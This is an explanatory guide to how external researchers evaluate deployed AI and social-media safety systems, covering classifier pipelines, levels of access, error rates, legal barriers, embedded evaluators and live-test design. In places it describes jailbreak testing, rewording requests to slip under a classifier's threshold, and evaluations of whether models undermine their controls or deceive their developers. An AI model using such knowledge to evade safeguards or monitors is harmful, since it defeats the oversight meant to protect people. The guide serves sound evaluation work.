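# How external researchers evaluate safety systems they cannot directly access

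## What a deployed safety system contains and what outsiders can see of it

Companies that run social media platforms and AI chat services try to keep out certain content, such as fraud, child sexual abuse material and instructions for building weapons. A *safety system* is everything in a deployed service that stops or limits such content. In a chat service, it includes refusals that the company trained into the AI model, separate classifiers that read the conversation, account restrictions, and human reviewers. Social media platforms also use classifiers, reviewers and account bans, and they can rank a post so low that few people see it.

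Companies publish summaries of their safety systems but withhold the details, partly because the details would help people get around the systems. An *outside researcher* is someone who evaluates a system without the company's internal access, whether or not the company cooperates. Outside researchers work from results, such as whether a request is answered or refused, or whether a post stays up or disappears. Several parts of the system could have produced any of these results, so it helps to know what the parts are before trying to measure them.

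### One message through an AI chat service

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026), the safety document released with the model, describes one such system in some detail. If a user asks Astra for help with a failing respiratory virus experiment, OpenAI treats the request as dual-use, meaning that the same advice could serve a vaccine laboratory or a weapons programme, and restricts it.

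How a safety system handles a message depends partly on who sent it. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a stricter refusal boundary for accounts that the company assesses as higher risk, at least for cybersecurity requests, and vetted life-science organisations can get a looser configuration for biology. A researcher who tests with one new account therefore learns about only one of the configurations in use.

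The next component is a fast topical classifier, which checks whether the conversation touches biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. If it does, a second model, which OpenAI calls a safety reasoner, places the response in a taxonomy of threats and blocks it if it is high-risk. The safety reasoner is a *guard model*, a classifier separate from the main model that checks inputs or outputs and blocks those it classifies as harmful. For other kinds of harm, OpenAI (2025) lists real-time classifiers for text, images and audio, along with blocklists from the Internet Watch Foundation, a charity that tracks child sexual abuse material. Users don't see the scoring. If the topical classifier flags a conversation but the safety reasoner clears the response, the user gets the same answer as if nothing had been flagged.

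The main model may also refuse a request itself, because OpenAI trained it to. In OpenAI's tests without guard models, Astra scored 0.998 for safety on severe biology requests and 0.978 for not refusing benign ones. The user can read the model's refusal but can't tell whether a guard model would have blocked the request anyway.

While the model writes, activation classifiers check its internal activations (the numbers that pass between its layers) for suspicious patterns. OpenAI uses them for higher-risk cases. If a classifier flags a pattern, the service stops sending text while a separate check runs, then either blocks the response or resumes it. From the outside, a false alarm looks like a short pause, which a slow connection can also cause.

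Account measures and human review come last. OpenAI gives accounts that cross certain thresholds a deeper automated review and sometimes a manual one. It may then add monitoring, restrict some capabilities, or suspend or ban the account. Researchers find out what happened to their own accounts, but not the thresholds, which vary by product and change over time, or whether a person reviewed the account.

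An experiment in *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) illustrates how hard it is to tell these parts apart from outside. The researchers ran both models themselves: a guard model named Jev, which scores each prompt for harmfulness, and the target model behind it. With no guard in place, the target model refused 196 of 970 prompts and answered 774. Jev had scored 481 of those 774 at 0.90 or above, so a deployment that blocks at 0.90 would stop them before they reached the target model. Someone who saw only the final results would count at least 677 unanswered prompts and could not tell that the target model alone would have refused only 196 of them.

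Some companies label responses that a safeguard has changed or blocked. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 covers two configurations of one model. Fable 5 is the publicly available one and has extra classifiers. When one of these classifiers is triggered in the web or mobile app, a less capable model (Claude Opus 4.8 at launch) answers instead and the user gets a notice. Through the API, the interface for software developers, the default is a block that comes with a reason category. Labels like these let testers break down a combined score. On the benchmark Agents' Last Exam, *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports a pass rate of 22.8% on tasks that Fable 5 answered itself, 17.6% on tasks that the safeguards diverted to Opus 4.8, and 22.0% overall, which implies that the safeguards diverted about 15% of the tasks.

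Fable 5 also launched with a safeguard that gave no notice. According to the original system card, which the programmer Simon Willison (2026) quoted and Anthropic has since changed, Anthropic would make answers worse for requests aimed at building frontier language models. It would do this by editing the prompt, pushing the model's activations in a chosen direction, or making small changes to its weights. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic, so a researcher who sent 10,000 randomly chosen requests would have triggered the safeguard about three times and seen only somewhat worse answers. People learned of it from Anthropic's own system card. Critics told Fortune (2026) that a tool should either do what they ask or tell them that it won't, and within days Anthropic switched to a visible fallback.

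### One post through a social media platform

When someone uploads a post advertising a fake investment scheme, software usually compares it with known prohibited material, and a classifier estimates how likely it is to break the rules, though details differ between platforms. If the score is very high, the platform may remove the post before anyone sees it. A middling score may send it to a queue for human review, and a low one lets it through. Outsiders see only the posts that get through, so they can count the scams the classifier missed but have no way to count those it caught.

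Once the post is public, users can report it. The person who files a report may learn the outcome, but other people don't learn how many reports the post received or how the platform ordered them for review. Reviewers often work from guidelines that are longer and more specific than the public rules.

If the decision goes against the post, the platform can remove it, label it, penalise the account, or show the post to fewer people. Removal is the easiest of these to observe. A researcher who saved a copy can check whether the post is still there, and frequent checks show roughly how long the platform took to remove it. The reason is harder to determine, because a post deleted by its author leaves much the same gap. Reduced visibility is harder to detect than removal, because the post stays at its address and most posts have low view counts anyway. The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms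 to give the author reasons for both removal and reduced visibility, and all but the smallest platforms must also send those reasons to a public database. Removed posts, suspended accounts and published enforcement records are a safety system's *public traces*.

Chat services leave far fewer public traces than social platforms because conversations are private. But anyone can test a chat service without involving another person, whereas a test post on a social platform may reach real users.

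### Levels of access

Auditors have borrowed terms from software testing to describe how much a company lets them see. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, took over three of them and added a fourth:

- *Black-box access* is the ability to send inputs and see outputs, and nothing more. It is enough to find out whether a service refuses a request in English and then grants the same request in Welsh.
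- *Grey-box access* adds a limited view of the inside, such as the probabilities behind the model's word choices or the verdicts of individual filters. With the verdicts, a researcher can tell whether the model refused or a filter blocked.
- *White-box access* is full access to the system, including the weights and the ability to train the model further. A researcher with this much access to a classifier could work out how many more scams it would catch, and how many more honest posts it would block, at a lower threshold.
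- *Outside-the-box access* covers information about how the company built and runs the system: documentation, training data, internal test results, deployment details. How long flagged accounts wait for a human reviewer is a question for this kind of access.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) contains the current version of the scheme. It keeps the first three terms and splits the fourth into a long list of things a company might share, including system logs, monitoring dashboards, internal reports and interviews with staff. That list matters a great deal for safety systems, because a researcher could have white-box access to every model in a service and still not know how many reviewers are on shift.

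*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) applies the levels to safety classifiers. It counts seeing the classifiers' responses as grey-box access, and inspecting and testing them apart from the model as white-box. It also counts the ability to switch classifiers off as black-box access, which gives evaluators more than the definition above does. Ordinary users can't switch classifiers off, and Casper and colleagues had listed the inability to study filters separately as a weakness of black-box audits. Most third-party evaluations are still black-box, though OpenAI did tell the private firms that tested Astra which stage had blocked their requests.

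Brundage and colleagues use the term *abstraction error* for the mistake of judging a whole system by one component. Published figures make this mistake easy. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in a set of cybersecurity jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safeguards). It tested the model without the production classifiers, so the figure measures only the model's trained refusals, and the deployed service presumably stops more.

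### Counting errors

Any system that sorts content into blocked and allowed makes two kinds of mistake. The *miss rate* is the share of harmful items it lets through, and the *false alarm rate* is the share of harmless items it blocks. Two more quantities relate these rates to everyday use: *prevalence*, the share of real traffic that is harmful, and *precision*, the share of blocked items that are harmful.

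The biosecurity organisation SecureBio tested Astra with its safeguards on. According to OpenAI, the system refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse and allowed 95.3% of the benign ones, giving a miss rate of 17.1% and a false alarm rate of 4.7%. The table applies these rates to 100,000 requests, of which 0.1% are harmful, a share invented for the example.

| | Blocked | Allowed | Total |
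|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 83 | 17 | 100 |
| Harmless | 4,695 | 95,205 | 99,900 |
| Total | 4,778 | 95,222 | 100,000 |

Precision here is 83 out of 4,778, or 1.7%. On a test set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests, the same system with the same two error rates would have a precision of about 95%. In general, with prevalence $\pi$, miss rate $m$ and false alarm rate $f$,

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi(1-m)}{\pi(1-m) + (1-\pi)f}$$

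and when $\pi$ is tiny the harmless traffic swamps everything else.

The example probably exaggerates the problem. Benign requests in a biosecurity test presumably resemble harmful ones more than everyday requests do, so the false alarm rate over all traffic should be well below 4.7%. OpenAI similarly warns that error rates on its deliberately difficult test sets do not represent average production traffic.

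Companies can count blocks in real traffic, and they sometimes publish the count, but it doesn't show how many of the blocks were correct. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes early data from Anthropic in which more than 95% of Fable sessions involved no fallback. The fallbacks in the remaining sessions could nearly all be false alarms. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the company retrained its biology classifier in August 2026 and cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in its own testing. The count would fall whether the classifier had become better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones or just more lenient. Anthropic checked that the new version still generally fires on harmful requests, but an outsider would have to send some to verify this.

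Both error rates also depend on who decides what the classifier should block. Anthropic defines a false positive as the classifier firing on content outside its intended scope, and that scope includes dual-use research. When a virologist's legitimate question goes to the weaker model, Anthropic can count the block as correct even though the virologist would consider it a false alarm.

Meta's enforcement reports use "prevalence" to mean the share of content views that are views of violating posts, which measures what remains after the safety system has acted. The nearest equivalent in the table is 17 out of 95,222, or about 0.02%.

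### Five kinds of claim

The most modest claim an outsider can make is that a particular input got past the safety system on a particular date, and one reproducible example proves it. Failing to find an example proves much less. Four private firms tried to break Astra's safeguards and found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria. OpenAI's own searches, which could draw on the model's reasoning and on internal policies, did find new jailbreaks, though possibly against a lower bar.

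To claim a failure rate on a test set, researchers need fixed inputs and a rule for what counts as a refusal. SecureBio's rule includes "soft" refusals, where a jury of models judges that a reply doesn't substantively answer the question. A stricter rule would have given a refusal rate no higher than 82.9% for the same replies.

People usually want to know the rate in real traffic. Estimating it requires either a representative sample of what users send or a way to reweight test results to match that traffic. Companies have the traffic, but outsiders usually don't. They can sample public posts on a social platform, except those the platform has already caught, but they can seldom sample private chats.

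To show that one system is better than another, a researcher should test both on the same inputs, and should not choose those inputs because they defeated one of the systems. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 97.3% of a set of high-risk biology jailbreaks, against 5.8% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. The prompts came from attacker models instructed to defeat earlier GPT models, so OpenAI expected the older models to do badly. A comparison also needs the rates at which each system allows harmful requests and blocks harmless ones. In SecureBio's test, Astra refused more of the harmful requests than GPT-5.6 Sol (82.9% against 66.2%) but allowed fewer of the benign ones (95.3% against 99%). If 0.1% of requests were harmful, an invented figure, Astra would stop 17 more harmful requests per 100,000 and block about 3,700 more harmless ones, which is an improvement only if those 17 could do enough harm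 to justify the extra blocking.

The most ambitious claim is that a change would reduce harm. This depends partly on how people respond, because someone who hits a block may rephrase, switch to another service or give up. OpenAI's reliance on refusals, blocks and bans in biology rests on the hypothesis that a person building a weapon would need repeated, tailored help over many steps, so a single response that gets through matters less than the obstacles along the way. That may well be right, but no test set, however large, could confirm it.

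Researchers should decide what they want to claim before they choose a method, because the claim determines how to collect the data. If they only want to show that a failure exists, they should search for the worst inputs and can ignore the hundreds that didn't cause one. Estimating the system's miss rate requires counting those inputs too. Researchers who start with the search may be tempted to report its success rate as the miss rate, which will usually be too high by an unknown amount.

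Researchers without internal access can use five methods. In a *live test*, they send designed inputs to the deployed system and record what it does. They can also collect public traces, for instance by saving posts and checking later which ones have disappeared. They can study a *stand-in*, an open or self-built system whose workings they can inspect, and measure how often its decisions match those of the deployed system. With a *stochastic model*, they replace the system's workings with probabilities, such as a fixed chance of removal per day, and calculate the results. An *agent-based simulation* also includes many simulated users, who post, get blocked and try again according to set rules.

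## Why outside researchers lack access, and what access is being offered

Researchers would need these five methods less if companies let them inspect safety systems directly. Companies give several reasons for refusing, and the law is sometimes an obstacle too. Since late 2025, regulators and AI companies have created a few ways to get access, mostly for small numbers of people and on narrow terms.

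### Terms of service, bans and lawsuits

The obvious way to study a chat service is to open an account and send requests it should refuse, but leading AI companies prohibit much of this in their terms of service. *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025), a policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), gives the example of jailbreaking ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini to assess threats to US national security. Researchers who do this anyway risk a ban and possibly a lawsuit.

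Companies have a respectable reason for such terms, since a researcher who asks for a nerve agent recipe looks the same to them as someone who wants to use one. Stanford HAI also points to a less respectable reason, companies' fear of exposing flaws in their products. Either way, a ban can ruin a study. If the company suspends an account after 60 of 200 planned prompts, the researcher has no results for the other 140, and a replacement account may get different treatment.

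Lawsuits are rarer, but social media researchers have faced them. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit, published reports about hate speech that stayed up on X (formerly Twitter). X sued it in July 2023, alleging that the group had broken the platform's terms by scraping posts (collecting them automatically) and that its reports had cost X tens of millions of dollars in advertising. A federal judge dismissed the case in March 2024, writing that X was trying to punish the group for its speech. The group still had to defend itself for eight months, which many university teams could not afford.

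### Rate limits and closed interfaces

A company that permits testing can still allow too little of it. Most services limit how many requests an account can send, to share computing capacity and stop abuse. Charnock and colleagues point out that these limits may prevent evaluators from getting statistically significant results.

Suppose a service allows 50 test requests a day and lets 17% of harmful requests through. After five working days, a researcher has 250 results and a margin of error of about 4.7 percentage points at 95% confidence. After 20 working days, the margin is about 2.3 points. Halving the error takes four times as long, and evaluators often don't have enough time. Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, and the UK AI Security Institute each had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Companies have to assign staff to supervise outside evaluations,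 and a long evaluation can delay a release.

Researchers who study social media mostly depend on data interfaces that the platforms can close or reprice. Twitter ended free access in 2023, after which large-scale access reportedly cost at least $42,000 a month. Elon Musk, its owner, said scammers and manipulators were abusing the free version. In August 2024 Meta shut down CrowdTangle, a tool that researchers and journalists used to follow public posts on Facebook and Instagram. Meta said its replacement, the Meta Content Library, held more complete data, but researchers have to apply for access and most news organisations don't qualify.

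### User privacy

Measuring a miss rate in real traffic means reading real messages. Their senders may object, particularly on chat services, where people discuss their health, work and marriages.

Companies sometimes cite privacy when the case for it is weaker. In August 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who ran Ad Observer, a browser extension that volunteers used to share the advertisements Facebook showed them. Facebook said the project endangered users' privacy and pointed to its obligations under a US Federal Trade Commission order. The commission replied that the order allowed for good-faith research in the public interest.

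Some operators don't have readable records of the traffic themselves, so an access agreement can't provide them to researchers. WhatsApp encrypts messages so that only the sender and recipient can read them, and some business customers of AI companies negotiate terms under which the company keeps no copies of their conversations. Researchers can still estimate a safety system's errors on such traffic by running a comparable system on data they are allowed to read.

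### Confidentiality and the fear of helping attackers

Anthropic writes in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it does not publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of the information would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive.

The security reason for limiting access is strongest for the safety system itself. Someone who can query a classifier directly and see its scores can reword a request until its score falls just below the blocking threshold. Charnock and colleagues warn that evaluators with access to safety classifiers would learn ways to bypass them, and that this knowledge could help adversaries if it leaked. Even the probabilities a model assigns to possible next words can reveal something about its size and architecture. Evaluators who work for several companies might also unintentionally carry know-how from one to another.

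Attackers also target evaluators. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, reported two incidents from spring 2026. In March, attackers stole a key to publicly available models and used up a substantial amount of METR's credit. In May, attackers probed METR's systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection that METR had exposed by mistake, but they failed. METR believes that nobody obtained sensitive information in either incident. These incidents are a reason for strict security at evaluators, but not for denying them access, since AI companies face attacks as well.

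Charnock and colleagues think companies can handle most of the risk with methods other industries already use. Evaluators can work through an interface that runs approved analyses without exposing the model's weights. Companies can give them temporary accounts, log what they open, and keep the most sensitive documents in a reading room. However, companies may not have people with both the experience and the time to set this up.

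### Test material that is illegal to make

For child sexual abuse material, the barrier is criminal law. In the UK, making an indecent image of a child is an offence even if software generates the image. A tester who asks an image model for one does not commit this offence if the model refuses, but may commit it if the model produces the image, which is the failure the test is meant to find.

To deal with this, the UK government proposed an amendment to its Crime and Policing Bill in November 2025 that would let ministers authorise AI developers and child-protection organisations to test whether models can produce such images. Authorised testers could also check safeguards against extreme pornography and non-consensual intimate images. The government argued that without such testing, the authorities could act only after someone had made and shared the images. The proposal offers little to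 an ordinary university group, which would still need authorisation or an authorised partner.

Researchers without authorisation can sometimes study the material without handling it. In 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory looked for abuse images in LAION-5B, a public dataset that developers had used to train image models. The team compared digital fingerprints of the dataset's images with those of known abuse images, and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection helped verify the matches. This method works for known images, but it doesn't show whether a classifier would catch a new one.

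### Safe harbours for good-faith research

In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed that AI companies address the threat of bans and lawsuits with two promises. Under the legal promise, a company would not sue researchers who test in good faith and follow agreed rules for disclosing what they find. Under the technical promise, it would not suspend their accounts for such testing. Because a company might be a poor judge of who deserves protection, Longpre and colleagues also suggested independent review of suspensions, or letting trusted institutions such as universities vouch for researchers in advance.

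Security researchers who look for flaws in ordinary software already have some protection. Many companies promise not to sue them, the field has established norms for reporting flaws, and the US Department of Justice has a policy of not prosecuting good-faith research. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for comparable protection in AI. When Stanford HAI published its brief in February 2025, none of the seven developers in the study offered comprehensive protection, although many prominent AI companies had promised the White House in 2023 to encourage outsiders to find and report problems.

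Companies may worry that attackers would pose as researchers. Advance approval by a university would address much of this worry, but it would exclude independent researchers who have no university to vouch for them. A safe harbour also makes a live test safer to run without giving the researcher any more information about how the system works, so access remains black-box.

### Article 40 of the Digital Services Act

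In the EU, researchers have a legal right to some platform data. Article 40 of the Digital Services Act applies to online platforms and search engines that reach at least 10% of the EU population each month, about 45 million people. *Vetted Researcher Data Access*, guidance from the Irish media regulator Coimisiún na Meán, describes the purpose of this access as studying systemic risks in the EU and assessing the measures that companies take against them. Those measures include safety systems.

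There are two routes. For data that is already public, such as posts and their view counts, qualifying researchers can go directly to the platform. For internal data, researchers need vetting. This route opened in October 2025, when the European Commission's detailed rules took effect, and it works as follows:

1. The researcher applies to a national regulator. The final decision lies with the regulator of the country where the platform has its EU base, which for many of the largest platforms is Ireland.
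2. The regulator checks that the applicant belongs to a research organisation, is independent of commercial interests, discloses the project's funding, can protect the data, needs what the application asks for, and will publish the results free of charge.
3. If the application passes, the regulator sends the platform a formal request for the data.
4. The platform has 15 days to ask for changes. It can argue that it doesn't have the data, or that sharing it would seriously endanger security or confidential information, including trade secrets. It must then propose another way to meet the request.
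5. The regulator decides whether to change the request.

A researcher could use this route to ask how a platform's classifiers scored a sample of posts, including posts it removed before anyone saw them. That would fill the largest gap in what outsiders can learn from public traces. The objections in the fourth step are a problem, though, because a platform can call details of its safety system a security risk or a trade secret.

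Platforms can also dispute what counts as data, because neither the Act nor the Commission's detailed rules define the word. Annabell (2026) argues in *Regulating a floating signifier* that platforms exploit this by treating "data" as aggregated, anonymised, predefined datasets of numbers. Under that definition, a researcher might get the monthly number of removed posts but not the posts themselves or the instructions that reviewers followed.

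The Commission has started to enforce the public-data route. In October 2025 it preliminarily found that Meta's and TikTok's procedures for researchers were too burdensome. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million, its first decision that a company had broken the Act. The decision covered X's misleading blue check marks, its inadequate advertising archive, and the obstacles it had created for researchers, including terms that barred eligible researchers from scraping public data. The fine makes similar terms riskier for other platforms but doesn't give researchers the missing data.

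Article 40 now covers more than social media. Peers (2026) reports in *Digital Services Act* that the Commission added Reddit, Roblox and ChatGPT to its list of very large services in August 2026. Bruns (2026), in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*, describes a talk by the researcher Katrin Weller, who considers Article 40 helpful but imperfect. The Act has no category for large AI services, so the Commission classified ChatGPT as a search engine because it can search the web. OpenAI could therefore argue that Article 40 doesn't cover conversations that involve no search, and it is uncertain how regulators would respond.

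Anyone can read the risk assessments and outside audits that the Act requires the largest services to publish every year. They are long and legalistic, but Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, describe a free searchable library of them that connects to AI assistants and gives page references. These documents are a good place to start because they may already contain a figure that would otherwise take a researcher months to estimate.

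### Levels of access for AI evaluations

No equivalent of Article 40 covers AI models in general. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks companies that sign it to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access but doesn't define the term. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access and match them to three terms in the code.

| Level | Access to the model | Information about it | Term in the code | Suitable for |
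|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box | Minimal | Best practice | A minor update, or a new model with low systemic risk |
| AL2 | Grey-box | Substantial | State of the art | A release with a large jump in capability |
| AL3 | White-box | Comprehensive | More innovative | A step change in capability, or a release that depends on the results |

In this scheme, a company can follow "best practice" and still tell evaluators almost nothing about the system. The proposal treats length of access separately, with options ranging from no access before release to more than 20 working days. A team with white-box access for three days may learn less than one with black-box access for a month.

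Charnock and colleagues designed these levels for tests of dangerous capabilities, such as whether a model can help make a weapon. The safety system interferes with such tests, so evaluators often ask the company to switch it off. But researchers who study the safety system need it on, ideally with a way to switch off one part at a time. A team with AL2 access to a model could therefore still be unable to measure how well the classifiers around it work for ordinary users.

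### Evaluators inside Anthropic

An *embedded evaluator* works inside the company and sees internal documents, tools and staff. The idea grew out of more limited arrangements. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test their most capable internal models and read the models' raw chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers.

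In September 2026 Anthropic promised to go further, with the consulting firm Accenture as its first partner. Accenture's work will include testing safeguards. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there are no standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled way to fund them. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic will pay Accenture itself but thinks pooled or government funding would be better. Accenture also makes money by helping businesses deploy AI, so it has commercial reasons to stay on good terms with AI companies.

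METR followed in October. Six of its staff now work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, with access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require redactions in categories of sensitive information that the parties defined beforehand. Anthropic decides what belongs in those categories.

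In November METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other AI developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether the findings depended on it. It published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss.

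A committee of the UK Parliament then asked Anthropic about the redactions. White (2026), who heads Anthropic's UK and Ireland business, refused to give the committee the unredacted report and accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify. Anthropic's commercial reason is plausible, and METR's right to describe the gaps is valuable. But readers outside Anthropic have to trust METR's judgement of evidence they can't see, as they previously had to trust Anthropic's.

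### Evaluators inside OpenAI

In September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". The programme OpenAI announced on November 16 is narrower. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations: Apollo Research, METR, Goodfire (an interpretability company, which studies the inner workings of models) and Transluce (a nonprofit research lab).

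Each of the four arrangements has its own terms. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describe two of them. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes OpenAI's description of the other two.

| Organisation | What it assesses | Some of the terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine their own alignment or the controls on them, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
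| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers, but will also publish findings |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; a test of OpenAI's monitors is planned | Sets its own priorities within that run |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's internal tests capture deception, manipulation and similar behaviour | Six weeks; no payment; OpenAI approves the staff |

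Under the publication terms, OpenAI can ask Transluce to redact intellectual property and other non-public information, and Transluce may not publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce can say publicly if the restrictions affected its conclusions, and a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the full version. OpenAI can't demand that Apollo Research redact a finding merely because it is unfavourable. But Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal.

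Critics mostly compared these terms with Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the assessors have very narrow scopes, that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher whom OpenAI had fired in October, said the company had overpromised and wanted to walk the promise back quietly. Mowshowitz welcomed the programme and the choice of evaluators but agreed that the programme falls short of Altman's promise. Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

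OpenAI responded that no standards exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list. Transluce and OpenAI plan a broader follow-up assessment in early 2027. These are reasonable answers to the criticism that the pilot is small, but they don't explain why Altman promised more.

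More than 100 researchers and heads of organisations had set out what they wanted two months before OpenAI's announcement, in AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They asked for:

- independent evaluators with full editorial control, no payment that depends on the findings and no other significant business with the company;
- several evaluators with different expertise, who are free to disagree in public;
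- openness about methods, findings and terms, with redactions limited in time and purpose, and direct contact with the company's board;
- protection from retaliation, including lawsuits and the loss of funding;
- access equal to that of senior employees who do comparable risk assessments.

OpenAI's programme does well on the number and variety of evaluators, who have been open about their terms, but it clearly falls short on access. METR's access at Anthropic comes closer to the letter's standard, but the redactions in its November report show how much evidence a company can withhold from readers, even when it welcomed the evaluation.

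### Why most researchers remain outside

The embedded teams are tiny, while thousands of researchers might want to study these systems. The companies choose which organisations to admit, and a doctoral student with a good idea for a test has no way to apply. The AI Evaluator Forum letter says that embedding should complement broader access for independent researchers, not replace it.

Most of the embedded work also focuses on the models rather than the safeguards on deployed services. OpenAI says that its initial assessments focus on models during training and internal use. These assessments may show whether a model deceives its developers, but they won't measure how often the deployed service wrongly blocks a virologist or lets a scammer through. Accenture's work for Anthropic does include safeguards, but for now outsiders who want an independent figure for a chat service's miss rate will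 usually have to estimate it.

Other researchers also need to be able to repeat a result. Irene Solaiman, chief policy officer of the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, said at a conference in October that inconsistent methods make evaluations hard to compare and that reproducing one may require the model's weights, EconoTimes reports. Outside researchers can't rerun an embedded evaluation, but they can rerun a live test with published prompts, as long as the company hasn't changed the system since.

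Article 40 is open to far more people, but it covers only risks in the EU and only the largest services. Its vetted route takes months and excludes anyone not affiliated with a research organisation. It doesn't suit a researcher who wants to know this month whether a new classifier blocks too much.

### What to establish before starting

Many problems with access are cheap to solve before a study and expensive afterwards. A researcher should be able to answer these questions before sending the first test input or collecting the first post:

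- Do the terms for this type of account allow the test? Save a dated copy. If they don't, ask the company for written permission, or ask a lawyer what the risks are.
- If the company suspends the account, whom can the researcher contact, and are the results so far still usable?
- Is it legal to possess the test inputs, and would it still be legal to possess the output if the safety system failed?
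- How many requests or posts can the researcher collect in the time available, and is the resulting margin of error small enough to answer the question?
- Does the account get the same safety system as ordinary users? A special research account may have looser settings or higher limits.
- Will the results show which component made a decision, or only that something blocked the request?
- Will the company change the system during the study, and would it tell the researcher?
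- Does the data include other people's messages? If so, who has to approve its use, where will it be stored, and when must the researcher delete it?
- Who pays for the work, and can the company end the arrangement if it dislikes the findings?
- Who can redact the report, on what grounds and for how long? The agreement should at least let the researcher say that redactions happened and whether the conclusions depend on the missing material.

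## Testing the live system with designed inputs and test accounts

A live test needs only black-box access and has six steps: write the policy as a rule, build harmful items and matching harmless ones, choose an interface, send each item several times, grade the outcomes, and calculate how uncertain the resulting rates are. The steps are the same for a chat service that should refuse nerve agent recipes and for a social platform that should stop adults from messaging children.

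### Write the policy as a rule

Researchers can't count misses until they know what the system should have blocked, and a category such as "fraud" isn't enough to decide that. Tuzhykov (2026), in *SITO*, tested Tuteliq Detect, a commercial service that screens messages for platforms with young users, and based the definition of a harmful message on whether a moderator needs to know about it. Under this rule, a scammer's message, a victim's account of an ongoing scam, and a bystander's report of an ongoing scam are all harmful. A warning about scams and a victim's account of a scam that is over are harmless.

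The service Tuzhykov tested flagged 95.1% of perpetrators' messages but only 63.6% of bystanders' reports. Tuzhykov would have missed this weakness, the service's main one, with a narrower rule. The test left off the service's optional settings for such reports, so the rate may differ on some platforms. A firm hired by the vendor paid for the study, but the vendor had no editorial control.

Researchers can judge a system's decisions by the company's policy or by another standard, and the choice changes what counts as an error. Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, tested nine systems on slurs, including reclaimed ones, which members of the targeted group use among themselves with pride or affection. The policy for Meta's guard model Llama Guard 3 prohibits content that demeans or dehumanises people, so a faithful reading would allow reclaimed slurs. The policy for Google's ShieldGemma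 explicitly mentions racial slurs, so blocking a reclaimed one may follow the policy even if the speaker's community considers it a mistake. Chance and Chang judged the systems by the community's standard, and none of the nine reliably matched it.

### Build harmful items and matched harmless ones

A *matched pair* is a harmful item and a harmless one that differ as little as possible. *HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) paired "I hate immigrants" with "I love immigrants". A system that flags both is probably reacting to the word "immigrants", but a test with only the first sentence would score it as correct.

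The false alarm rate depends heavily on which harmless items the researcher includes. Tuzhykov tested Tuteliq Detect with five types. It flagged 10 of 171 minimal edits of harmful messages (5.8%) and 8 of 624 legitimate messages on the same topics, such as a bank's genuine warning (1.3%). It flagged none of the 358 educational texts, accounts of past incidents and unrelated messages. A researcher could therefore have reported anything from 0% to 5.8% for the same system, so a report should give the rate for each type.

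Researchers can also use a stricter score, the share of pairs in which the system classifies both items correctly. A system that flags everything scores zero on this measure. Tuteliq Detect got 139 of 149 pairs right (93.3%).

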